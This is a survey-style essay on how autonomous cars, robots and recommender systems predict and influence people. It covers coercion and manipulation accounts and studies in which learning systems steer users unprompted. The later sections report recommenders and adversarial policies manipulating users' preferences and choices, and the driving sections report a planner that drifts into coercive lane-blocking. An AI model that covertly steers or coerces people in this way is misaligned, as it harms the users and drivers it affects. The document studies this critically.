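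Prediction models can also have the opposite fault and ignore interactions between agents. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) used Shapley values to show that several models, contrary to their designers' claims, did not use interactions when trained on popular data sets. The models did use interactions on SportVU, a set of sports recordings in which interactions play a larger role. A planner with a model that ignores interactions would freeze more often than it needs to.

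### What the newer tests measure

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that conditioning a model on an action doesn't by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took, a problem it calls the "prediction-intervention mismatch". Yet *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) observes that benchmarks typically score forecasts made without information about the planner's future move.

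In one of the more direct comparisons, Distelzweig and colleagues kept their planner the same, swapped its forecasts, and scored the results out of 100.

| Forecast | 30 lane-change scenes | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the planner's intent | 89.07 | 85.35 |
| Learned, but ignoring the planner's intent | 84.71 | 85.49 |
| Constant velocity | 85.28 | 84.11 |

Conditioning helped in the lane changes, mostly by letting the car make more progress. None of the three forecasts led to an at-fault collision there. Conditioning made no difference on Test14-hard, a selection of scenes that an earlier planner handled badly. The simulations show that conditioned forecasts can improve driving among simulated drivers that can react to the car, but they included no human drivers.

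A second comparison shows how a planner can exploit errors in its own forecast. The planner uses one forecast for many similar plans, so it penalises plans that depart from the one the forecast assumed. Without the penalty, it made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on Test14-hard and by 6.7 points in the lane changes, which is equivalent to two of the 30 scenes. Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome favours plans whose forecast is too optimistic.

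World models, which generate video of what might follow an action, can also make optimistic predictions. Recorded driving contains few crashes, so the training data rarely shows a gap closing completely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a car that keeps moving towards a pedestrian dummy crossing the road. A model called Vista generates a future in which the dummy stays at about the same distance, so continuing looks harmless. A second model generates one in which the car gets closer to the dummy.

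These models vary widely in how optimistic they are. *MiraBench* (2026) found that one model was biased towards showing success in 83.3% of its clips and another in 3.4%, with about 30 clips for each model. The paper covers robots handling tasks, not the reactions of other agents.

In one scene generated in *BirdDreams* (2026), the planner's car cuts into a lane and the vehicle behind slows down. People compared pairs of videos and marked faults such as a car failing to brake when somebody cut in. This tests whether a reaction looks realistic, not how often it would happen. A video of a driver making room looks equally convincing whether 82% or 55% of drivers would do it.

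Another benchmark, *CausalDriveBench* (2026), tests influence in the other direction. In one task, a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk, and the model has to predict how its own car should move.

A forecast error does harm only if it affects the plan, and it often will. When *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered three driving models' internal forecasts of surrounding vehicles, the models' own plans changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases. In other cases the plan stayed reasonable despite a poor forecast, so a planner doesn't always need a precise forecast.

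### Drivers who aren't maximising the assumed reward

A designer can avoid some of the problems with recordings by working out what a driver should do, given what the driver wants, as Sadigh's leader-follower planner does. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly tries to recover the "internal incentive" behind a driver's behaviour, and makes its forecast depend on the planner's future plan. These models usually allow for mistakes, but assume that a mistake is exponentially less likely the worse it is for the driver.

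In the game of chicken, suppose the car has committed to going, and a crash would cost each side C. The driver gets 0 for yielding and −C for going, so the model puts the chance that the driver goes anyway at

1 / (1 + e^C).

For C = 10, this is about 1 in 22,000. If 1% of drivers are looking at a phone and drive on regardless, the true figure is more than 200 times higher.

The error matters more the worse a crash would be. The car gains from committing only if the chance of a refusal is below 1/(C + 1). The model's estimate is below that for every C, so a planner that relies on it would commit however bad the crash would be. But if 1% of drivers aren't looking, committing stops being worthwhile once C exceeds 99.

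There is fairly little direct evidence of how real drivers depart from such models. Sadigh's ten participants didn't react exactly as predicted. One cause may be that people don't take everything around them into account. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer such biases from behaviour, including whether a driver's attention to another vehicle depends on its direction. Its driving experiment uses only ten recorded scenes.

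Hoang and Low instead assume that people reason only to a limited depth. At level 0, an agent treats the other's actions as random and plans around them. At each higher level, it assumes that the other reasons at some lower level. This approach doesn't assume that everyone has worked out an equilibrium, but each agent still responds perfectly to whatever it believes, so the model doesn't cover a driver who hasn't seen the car.

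### Assuming reactions when there is little data

A home or factory robot has no archive of 18 years of people reacting to it. In their study with diamonds on a screen, Pandya and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the forecast into two parts. The robot first infers which goal the person had in mind from how they have moved so far. It then estimates which goal they will switch to once the robot has picked its own:

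P(new goal | old goal, robot's goal) ∝ exp(−β × score),

where the score is

w₁ × distance from the person to the new goal − w₂ × distance from the new goal to the robot's goal + w₃ × distance from the new goal to the old one.

People are therefore expected to prefer goals that are nearby, away from the robot's goal, and close to their original choice. The researchers set the weights by hand. The method needs little data because it assumes this description of people is correct.

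In simulation, the score did almost as well as a neural network trained on 3.5 million data points, with 7.5 goals per game against 7.7. But the simulated people followed simple rules. One type chose the nearest goal that the robot didn't seem to want, which is close to what the score assumes, and the other never gave way. The researchers left the neural network out of the study with people because they had no large data set of real people doing the task.

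The simulations also put the robots in the wrong order.

| Robot | Simulated, stubborn | Simulated, uncertain | Simulated, average | 21 real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest diamond | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 18.9 |
| Reactive | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| Proactive | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 17.1 |

The real games were longer than the simulated ones, so only the robots' ranking can be compared. The robot that ignored its partner ranked last in the simulated average but first with people. The uncertain simulated person alone gives the same ranking as the real participants. The average gave a different ranking because half of the simulated partners were stubborn. On these figures, the nearest-diamond robot beats the proactive one whenever fewer than about 19% of partners are stubborn, and most of the participants could evidently follow when they had to.

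The simulations were also wrong about which robot would change people's minds more often. The uncertain simulated person switched goals in 42% of games with the reactive robot and 18% with the proactive one. Real participants agreed less that the reactive robot had made them change their choice, with an average rating of 1.7 out of 5 against 2.7 for the proactive robot (p = 0.002). Self-reports and counted switches are different measures, but the mismatch matters because the model was meant to predict how a robot's choice affects a person's, and the proactive robot was meant to be the courteous one.

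### Goals that change midway

Most of the probing methods described earlier assume that a person keeps the same goal. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) extended their cooking task to people who abandon one recipe for another. With 30 recipes, there are 30 × 29 = 870 possible switches.

It is hard for the robot to decide which of the person's past actions are still evidence of what they want. Someone who has fetched berries and yogurt for a smoothie may now want a parfait, which uses both ingredients. The robot would lose good evidence by discarding the whole history, but if it keeps everything, actions specific to the old recipe will skew its predictions.

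The robot therefore keeps up to three candidate histories, each a subset of the person's past actions. It assumes the person's goal is unchanged as long as one of these histories fits some recipe, and infers a change when none does. It then looks for the largest set of past actions that could belong with the latest one, dropping those that few recipes share. To reveal the new goal, the robot again does the steps that many recipes share.

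Ghose and colleagues tested this on three kinds of simulated cook. One never changed recipe, one changed once at a random moment, and one did the same but also made a mistake on 10% of steps. The researchers compared their method with Recursive Bayesian, an earlier method that allows for changing goals but relies only on observation. They also compared it with two probing methods designed for fixed goals: information gain and a version of their own critical decision points that ignores earlier actions.

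When the cook never switched recipes, the new method and Recursive Bayesian both settled on the right recipe around the middle of the task, sooner than the two probing methods. When the cook did switch, the new method found the new recipe soonest and wasted few steps, including with the cook who made mistakes. The probing methods often missed the change. A robot that acts to reveal someone's goal but doesn't allow for that goal changing can therefore do worse than one that just watches.

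The result for the cook who made mistakes is more impressive, because a mistake can look like a change of mind. The tasks averaged 28.7 steps and the cook took about half of them, so roughly three in four cooks would make at least one mistake.

In a trial with a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender, while Recursive Bayesian didn't detect it until the last step. This was a single demonstration by someone who knew how the system worked.

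The robot again starts with a complete list of recipes, whereas a driver might do something that isn't on any list. The simulated cooks switched at random, so the test leaves out people who change their minds because of what the robot does.

### People who change because of the planner

Drivers also change in response to the planner, as people did when they learned to pass the leader-follower car, so collecting new data helps only for a while. Suppose the car in the merging example records its own merges and corrects its estimate from 82% to 55%. If drivers who used to make room then get tired of being cut off, and their probability of yielding falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the true figure drops to 40%. The corrected estimate accounts for hidden cues but is again too high.

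Accurate predictions can also mislead when the predictor helps bring about the outcome. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how an internet platform can make its forecasts more accurate by pushing users towards what it predicted. Similarly, a car that predicts the driver behind it will yield, and then blocks the lane, will usually be right whatever kind of driver that is.

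### Tests that share the planner's assumptions

A simulator can't reveal an error that it shares with the planner. If its drivers come from the same recordings as the response model in the merging example, 82% of them will make room when the car merges, so the planner will pass its test even though 45% of real drivers refuse to make room. Running more simulations would only estimate the 82% more precisely. The same problem arises if the simulated drivers maximise the reward that the planner attributes to people, or follow a programmed rule about uncertainty, as BAIT's did.

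Simulators are still useful if their drivers differ from the planner's model in ways that matter. A researcher could simulate the merging example with cues that the simulated drivers can see but the planner can't, and check whether the planner predicts 82% or 55%. Pandya and colleagues' results suggest also varying the mix of people and reporting results for each type separately. In their simulations, the best robot depended on how many partners were stubborn, but the average didn't show this.

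The most direct test on the road is to choose the car's move at random. Whenever edging in and waiting would both be safe, however the other driver responded, the car would pick one at random and record the response. Random choice breaks the link between the move and any hidden cue. In the merging example, about 50 merges chosen this way would be enough to show that the prediction was wrong, since around 27 drivers would make room instead of the predicted 41. A safety filter would have to exclude situations where either move could be unsafe, and the result would not apply to those.

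Rare refusals are much harder to measure. Suppose a crash would be so bad that committing is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 driver in 1,001 refuses. The car would need to complete around 3,000 merges without a single refusal before its designers could be reasonably confident that the rate is that low. Drivers' reactions would also have to stay the same throughout the test, even as the car kept pushing in front of them.

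## When influence becomes manipulation or coercion

A planner can correctly predict how a person will respond and still bring about that response in a way the person has reason to resent. When a car blocks the lane, its prediction that the driver behind will brake is nearly always right, because the driver has no other sensible option. Critics describe some influence of this kind as coercion, which roughly means making the other agent's alternatives unacceptable, and some as manipulation, which roughly means exploiting or bypassing the other agent's reasoning. Philosophers define both terms in competing ways, so whether the car's behavior counts as either can depend on the definition used.

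### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In a form slightly simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another out of an action if

- the coercer aims to keep the other person from choosing it,
- the coercer communicates that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it,
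- the other person finds this credible, and
- the other person doesn't do it, partly to make that consequence less likely.

A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint meets all four conditions. But a salesman also attaches an unwelcome consequence to a choice, since a customer who doesn't pay for a holiday doesn't get one. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the consequence with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise have been in. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber is threatening to make his victim worse off than the baseline. A customer who refuses to pay is no worse off than before, so the salesman is making an offer.

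Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of his cases, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ.

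Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline, so a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often because the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. It is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thinks several baselines can be useful, depending on what is at issue.

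David Zimmerman argued that some offers coerce too. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island, and also stops anyone there from building a boat. The job is better than nothing, but the employer has kept the person from getting anything better. Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the person could have had without that interference.

Nozick's account covers threats but leaves out direct force. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like his "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. An older tradition, going back at least to Aquinas, defines coercion by the coercer's power to impose a decision, and includes physical force. The difference matters for cars because they influence people mostly by occupying space.

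### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. In an influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In the second group, manipulation is trickery that gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. In the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail.

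Each idea misses some clear cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and peer pressure can work without any false beliefs. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why two such different things are both manipulation.

Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence account translates easily into a test for machines. In his view, a person is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour only because they are unaware of it. An engineer could ask whether a car would still influence drivers if they all knew exactly what it was doing and why.

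### Criteria for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for signs of manipulation that a system's designers never intended. They describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward. In a causal diagram, this incentive is a path from the system's action through the person's behaviour to the reward. Any planner that scores its actions by the responses it predicts has such a path. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers can hide the incentive by giving the system an inaccurate model in which its actions don't affect people. Predict-then-plan uses such a model for a car, but this leads to the frozen robot problem.

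In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that meeting this definition does not show whether a system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible. One definition they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. This is hard to check in a language model, whose model of the world is implicit in its network. It is much easier to check in most of the driving planners described earlier, because engineers write down the reward and can inspect the predicted responses. Engineers could see from a log that the planner evaluated waiting and chose to block the lane because it predicted that the driver would brake.

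Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. People who are aware of the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The paper also gives Wood's narrower definition of coercion, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. Suppose a driver notices that a car is trying to slow them down and dislikes it, but has a free lane alongside. The driver is being coerced under the first definition but not under Wood's.

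Researchers still disagree about the role of covertness in manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

Judging whether an action is harmful requires a baseline for comparison, just as judging coercion does. Under one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. But "without it" could mean that the system does something else or that the system doesn't exist, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing between these baselines involves a value judgement.

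### A car that brakes until the driver changes lane

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* describes an autonomous car that influences a driver, supposedly for the driver's own good. On a simulated two-lane highway, the driver is behind the car in the outer lane but would like to go faster, and could do so in the inner lane. The car blocks the driver to prompt a lane change because, the paper claims, many drivers don't think of changing lanes unless something blocks them.

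First, it finds out whether the driver wants to go faster. Both vehicles start at 20 metres per second, 100 metres apart, and the driver's preferred speed is 25. The car begins with 30 candidate speeds, all equally likely, and alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. When probing, it chooses the moves that maximise

expected divergence between its current belief and its belief five seconds later,

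using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It therefore looks for moves that would change its mind the most, with a separate safety term to restrain it.

After 50 seconds, the probing car's most likely estimate of the other driver's preferred speed was 23.56 metres per second. The estimate from a car that only watched was 19.86, because a driver stuck behind a car travelling at 20 appears to prefer that speed.

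If the estimate is above 23, the car starts to influence the driver. It lines up with the widest gap in the inner lane and brakes, and the driver moves over shortly afterwards. The planner again uses the driver's preferences to predict the driver's best response, and maximises its own score. The designers decide whether that score also reflects the driver's interests.

The driver's speed rose by 20%, but this disrupted traffic in the inner lane. The speed changes of the average background vehicle added up to about 15.7 metres per second. The simulation gives no evidence about whether real drivers would react this way. The simulated driver uses a standard formula for following the car in front, which doesn't cover lane changes, and the paper doesn't describe a rule for them.

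Whether the driver is better off depends on the baseline. Compared with staying behind the car at 20 metres per second, the driver gains by changing lanes. But if the road ahead was clear, the driver could have done 25 in the same lane without the car in front. By Zimmerman's comparison, the car is itself the obstacle that makes the driver change lanes. In the car's favour, faster drivers are normally expected to overtake slower ones, and this driver would eventually have had to.

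### Applying the accounts to four cases

The table applies the accounts to this car and to three other kinds of influence. "Trapping" means doing to a person what the robot LILI did to its target, which it kept moving between convenient positions.

| Case | Coercion: Nozick | Coercion: Wertheimer | Manipulation: hidden influence | Manipulation: trickery | Manipulation: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
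| Edging into a gap | Only if the driver thinks the car is committed | No, the driver can hold speed | No | Only if the driver thinks the car is committed | Mild |
| Braking until the driver changes lane | Doubtful, since the car blocks rather than threatens | Rarely, since the driver can follow slowly | Yes, if the driver misses the purpose | Yes, if the driver blames traffic ahead | Yes |
| Trapping | No | No | Yes | Possibly | No |
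| Keeping a driver unsure | Yes, if the driver yields for fear of a crash | Yes, if yielding is the only reasonable choice | Partly, since the driver may not know the reason | Only if the car would in fact give way | Yes |

Under most of the accounts, edging into a lane is permissible, and this is the case on which they come closest to agreeing. The car's purpose is obvious, and if it backs off when the driver refuses to yield, refusing leaves the driver no worse off. But the driver can't see that the car will back off. Nozick's account requires a threat to be credible, not real, so a driver who brakes in fear may have been coerced even if the car was about to back off. If the car does block the lane, the driver's only acceptable response is to brake, which satisfies Wood's definition and one of Wertheimer's two conditions. The other condition depends on whether the driver had a right to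 that stretch of road.

The accounts of coercion and manipulation differ most on trapping. The robot threatens nothing, never gets in anyone's way and leaves every option open, so by the accounts of coercion it does nothing wrong. But trapping can still be a clear case of manipulation, because the robot deliberately ends each encounter in a place that will send the other person where it wants them. The influence works only while it is hidden, since someone who knew about it could stop reacting.

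Keeping a driver unsure could fail every test in the table, and participants' median trust in Mun and colleagues' influence-only car was 2 out of 7. But it matters whether the driver's doubt is justified. If a car refuses to give way in 27% of encounters, chosen at random, the driver is right to be unsure, and the manufacturer could publish the figure without weakening the effect. If the car always gives way in the end, the doubt depends on a bluff that would stop working once drivers knew about it. Both policies put pressure on the driver, but only the bluff fails Strudler's test.

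### How a planner can coerce without being told to

In the merging example, 30.5% of drivers refuse to make room when the car edges in, but only 1% refuse when it blocks the lane. Suppose a refusal leads to a crash 5% of the time when the car edges in, because it can usually back out, and 50% of the time when it blocks. The overall chance of a crash is then 1.5% for edging in and 0.5% for blocking. A planner that penalises estimated risk will block, even though doing so makes a refusal ten times as likely to end in a crash.

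A planner that only minimised risk would probably wait. The tendency towards coercion comes from combining two ordinary goals, making progress and avoiding risk. The reward for progress counts against waiting, and the penalty for risk then favours whichever merge the driver is least able to refuse.

The usual model of drivers makes this problem hard to see, because the predicted chance of refusal depends only on how much more it costs the driver to refuse than to yield. Suppose yielding costs 1 and refusing costs 5 when a merge leaves plenty of room, while yielding costs 6 and refusing costs 10 when it cuts in close. The difference is 4 in both cases, so the model predicts that 1 / (1 + e^4), or 1.8%, of drivers will refuse. If refusals are equally likely to end in a crash, the planner's risk cost is the same for both merges, although yielding costs the driver six times as much in the second.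 The risk cost also doesn't depend on whether the driver had an acceptable alternative.

Carroll and colleagues observe that coercion can be attractive to an agent because its results are "potentially more certain". They don't discuss risk penalties in driving, but the same reasoning applies to the risk-penalising planner by Mustafa and colleagues. That planner has an incentive to coerce others even though no designer asked it to. It also meets the description of intent, because it compares its options by predicting how others will respond to each.

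The usual tests wouldn't distinguish a driver who willingly makes room from one who brakes in alarm, because both cases count as a successful merge without a collision.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that as planners get better at predicting people, they tend to go from too cautious to too aggressive. One of the researchers, Anca Dragan, also worked on Sadigh's leader-follower car. They keep that car's method of predicting the driver's best response but change its cost to

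car's cost = selfish cost + λ × courtesy cost,

where

courtesy cost = max{0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative}.

The weight λ sets how much the driver's inconvenience counts in the car's planning. Because of the max, the car is not rewarded for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In the example above, if the alternative is an undisturbed drive with a cost of zero, the courtesy cost is 1 for the roomy merge and 6 for the close one, so the planner can now distinguish the two.

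Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the car isn't there, the car is there only to help the driver, or the car carries on as before. The choice can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a driver wants to turn right onto a road where the car is approaching from the left. Suppose that turning at once costs the driver 1, waiting costs 4, letting the driver go first costs the car 2, and λ is 1. (These numbers are illustrative.)

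| Alternative | Driver's cost in the alternative | Courtesy cost if the car goes first | Cheaper for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 1 | 3 | Yielding |
| The car is there only to help | 1 | 3 | Yielding |
| The car carries on as before | 4 | 0 | Going first |

In Sun and colleagues' simulation, the car likewise yields under the first two alternatives and goes first under the third. An engineer therefore has to settle Nozick's dispute about baselines before the car can drive.

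In a simulated lane change, the car left a larger gap as λ increased, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them. It also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned at once and made the driver brake.

Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive this way using recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the lane changes, one with the courtesy term and one without, and used each to simulate the other 53. The paths simulated with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. But leaving room also protects the merging driver from being hit, so the better fit may partly reflect self-interest that the cost function without the courtesy term didn't capture.

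The courtesy term measures what drivers lose when they respond as predicted, but not what would happen if they refused. If a car blocks the lane so that a light touch of the brakes is enough to avoid a crash, the driver loses little but still has only one acceptable option. The term also does not prevent hidden influence, since a car can mislead drivers without slowing them down. It therefore deals with harm better than with coercion or manipulation.

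Courtesy can also help one road user at another's expense. In a scenario with a third vehicle, the car was programmed to be courteous only to the driver, and it backed up to block the third vehicle so that the driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to many people at once is an unsolved problem and that λ is hard to set. They doubt that cars should simply learn λ from human drivers, because people's behaviour may not be what a car should aim for.

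### Guidance that leaves the choice to people

A planner can also influence people by showing them what it intends and leaving the decision to them. Nakahashi and Yamada call this implicit guidance in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021). As in legible motion, the planner assumes people infer its goal from its movements. It also assumes they may then change their own goal to match, so it chooses moves that make a good joint plan easy to recognise.

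In the experiment, an online maze game, a participant and an agent had to trap one of two fleeing targets by approaching it from both sides, and neither player could turn back. It was hard to tell which target they could catch in the fewest steps, because the routes had similar lengths or the nearer target had an escape route, but the agent knew. A supportive agent assumed the participant's choice was fixed and tried to help with it. An explicit agent pointed out the best target. An implicit agent could take a slightly longer path that showed where it was heading.

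Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 adults in Japan and excluded three who failed simple check tasks. Everyone played five games with each agent. Participants caught the best target significantly more often with implicit or explicit guidance than with the supportive agent (p < 0.01), and the two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly. But participants felt they had more initiative with the implicit agent than with the explicit one (p < 0.01).

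This is encouraging, because the participants performed better and could still have chosen the other target. But their sense of control doesn't show that they were in control. Participants weren't told about the implicit guidance, and they didn't rate the guiding agents' targets as any easier to identify than the supportive agent's (p = 0.167). Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people may not have recognised the guidance as the agent's intention. If so, participants may have felt autonomous partly because they didn't notice the influence. The hidden-influence account treats that as a mark of manipulation. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants how the agent works and checking whether they still follow it and still feel in control.

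Nakahashi and Yamada also measured autonomy with a single question. The explicit agent's display showed extra information, which they think may have made it harder to work with. The participant and the agent had the same goal, whereas in a merge the car may have a reason to guide the driver towards the choice that suits the car.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

One reply to all these worries is that everybody on a shared road influences everybody else. A driver who signals, slows down or just takes up space changes what others do. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that almost any AI system that deals with people influences them, and that some would be useless if they didn't. For example, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises has to influence students to help them learn.

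The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example against a related defence of nudges, that some influence is inevitable. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this. Similarly, drivers can't avoid slowing one another down, but that doesn't excuse braking to move somebody into another lane.

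But Jones could have left his rival alone without making anyone else worse off, an option that a car at the end of its lane may not have. In the second scenario in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, an autonomous car and the driver behind it both have to leave a lane that is about to end, and the gaps in the next lane are too small for the driver. If the car waits for the traffic to pass, both come almost to a stop. Instead, it merges first and slows down to open a gap for the driver.

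To open a gap of the right size, the car needs a good estimate of how much room the driver wants. A car that probed the driver estimated about 48 metres, while one that only watched estimated about 109. Because the probing car opened a smaller gap, its total speed changes were 40% smaller than the watching car's. The driver's were 14% smaller, and those of the surrounding traffic were 38% smaller. Both cars influenced the traffic, so the comparison shows the value of a good estimate. The paper argues that waiting would be worse still but doesn't simulate it.

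Refusing to influence anyone therefore also harms people, including the driver stuck behind the car. A move can also be coercive without being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think coercion is always unjustified, since societies rely on it to enforce their laws. A car that blocks a lane to protect someone lying in the road coerces the drivers behind it, but they would presumably want it to. Blocking a lane to save a few seconds is much harder to justify when the car could have signalled, edged in and left the other driver free to refuse.

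## Whether learning systems come to steer people without being told to

A driving planner that blocks a lane to lower its risk has an explicit model of how the other driver will react, but a news feed or a chatbot may have no such model of its users. Such a system learns which outputs get more clicks or better ratings. Researchers disagree about whether it will also learn to change its users without being told to.

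### Russell's argument about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that learning systems will come to steer people without being told to. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his passage on social media algorithms that maximise clicks. Russell writes that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making its users more extreme.

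The argument that learning systems come to steer people without being told to has three premises: the system's reward depends on how the user responds, what the system shows now changes how the user responds later, and training counts rewards far enough ahead to connect the two.

Suppose a feed shows one item per visit, and a user with mixed tastes clicks half the time. If the feed shows only angry political stories, the user clicks on 40% of them for three visits, then acquires a taste for them and clicks on 80%. (These numbers are invented.) Steering the user this way loses the feed 0.3 clicks in total over the first three visits and gains it 0.3 on every later one, so its total is higher from the fifth visit on. A feed trained to maximise the next click would never steer the user this way, but one trained to maximise total clicks over ten visits would, because steering brings an expected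 6.8 clicks instead of 5.

The user's responses also become more predictable, with their entropy falling from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, but the feed gains from the extra clicks, not from the predictability.

The forum questioner accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would steer people without being told to, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it might be indistinguishable from noise or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing somebody to a new channel may also lead to more clicks without changing what they want.

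A large platform can often detect small effects despite noise. About 40,000 visits of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise in the click rate from 50% to 51%. It is harder to work out which of many earlier recommendations caused the rise. According to one reply on the forum, Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, using a method that can plan ahead, but it was unclear whether planning ahead made any difference.

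Russell's conclusion therefore requires that the incentive to steer people exists, that systems learn to respond to it during training, and that they act on it once deployed.

### Tests for a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw a similar distinction between an incentive being present and a learner acting on it. They call an incentive revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does act on it. Designers often hide an incentive by training the learner to maximize only immediate rewards, so that the later benefits of changing its users don't affect what it learns.

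To test how well this works, they used a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate. In this test that is the desired result, because cooperating represents changing one's users now to benefit later.

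Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed, but learners often failed under population-based training, which runs many of them side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. No individual learner looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the program compared them, so it copied them.

A short-sighted learner can also fail without this selection. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much reward each action brings. Each time a learner that has been cooperating cooperates again, it gets a point for its previous move but credits the point to its current one. In three of five runs, such a learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

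Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. They designed the simulation so that seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Recommenders trained this way caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones trained without it, but only above 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

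The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its users, the next learner would get the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Recommenders that shift simulated tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested Russell's third step more directly by training one recommender on immediate engagement and another on longer-term engagement. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the available items seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

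The long-horizon recommender strongly shifted users' tastes away from where they started and towards a single region. It got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had roughly zero value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but much less. Short-sighted training can therefore remove the incentive to change people without removing the influence.

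Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on this incentive. The result shows that training can lead a system to act on the incentive when the incentive is large and users respond strongly, but not how often either condition holds on a real platform.

### Adversaries trained on models of people

A learned policy can steer real people, at least in simple laboratory tasks. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network, and tested the adversary on people recruited online.

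In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided when each square would give a reward, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the square the adversary was steering them toward 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary did this mainly by assigning the other square's rewards to moments when the participant was unlikely to choose it, so participants didn't see most of them.

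Participants in the second task had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary faced 139 people and raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by choosing when the rare symbols appeared.

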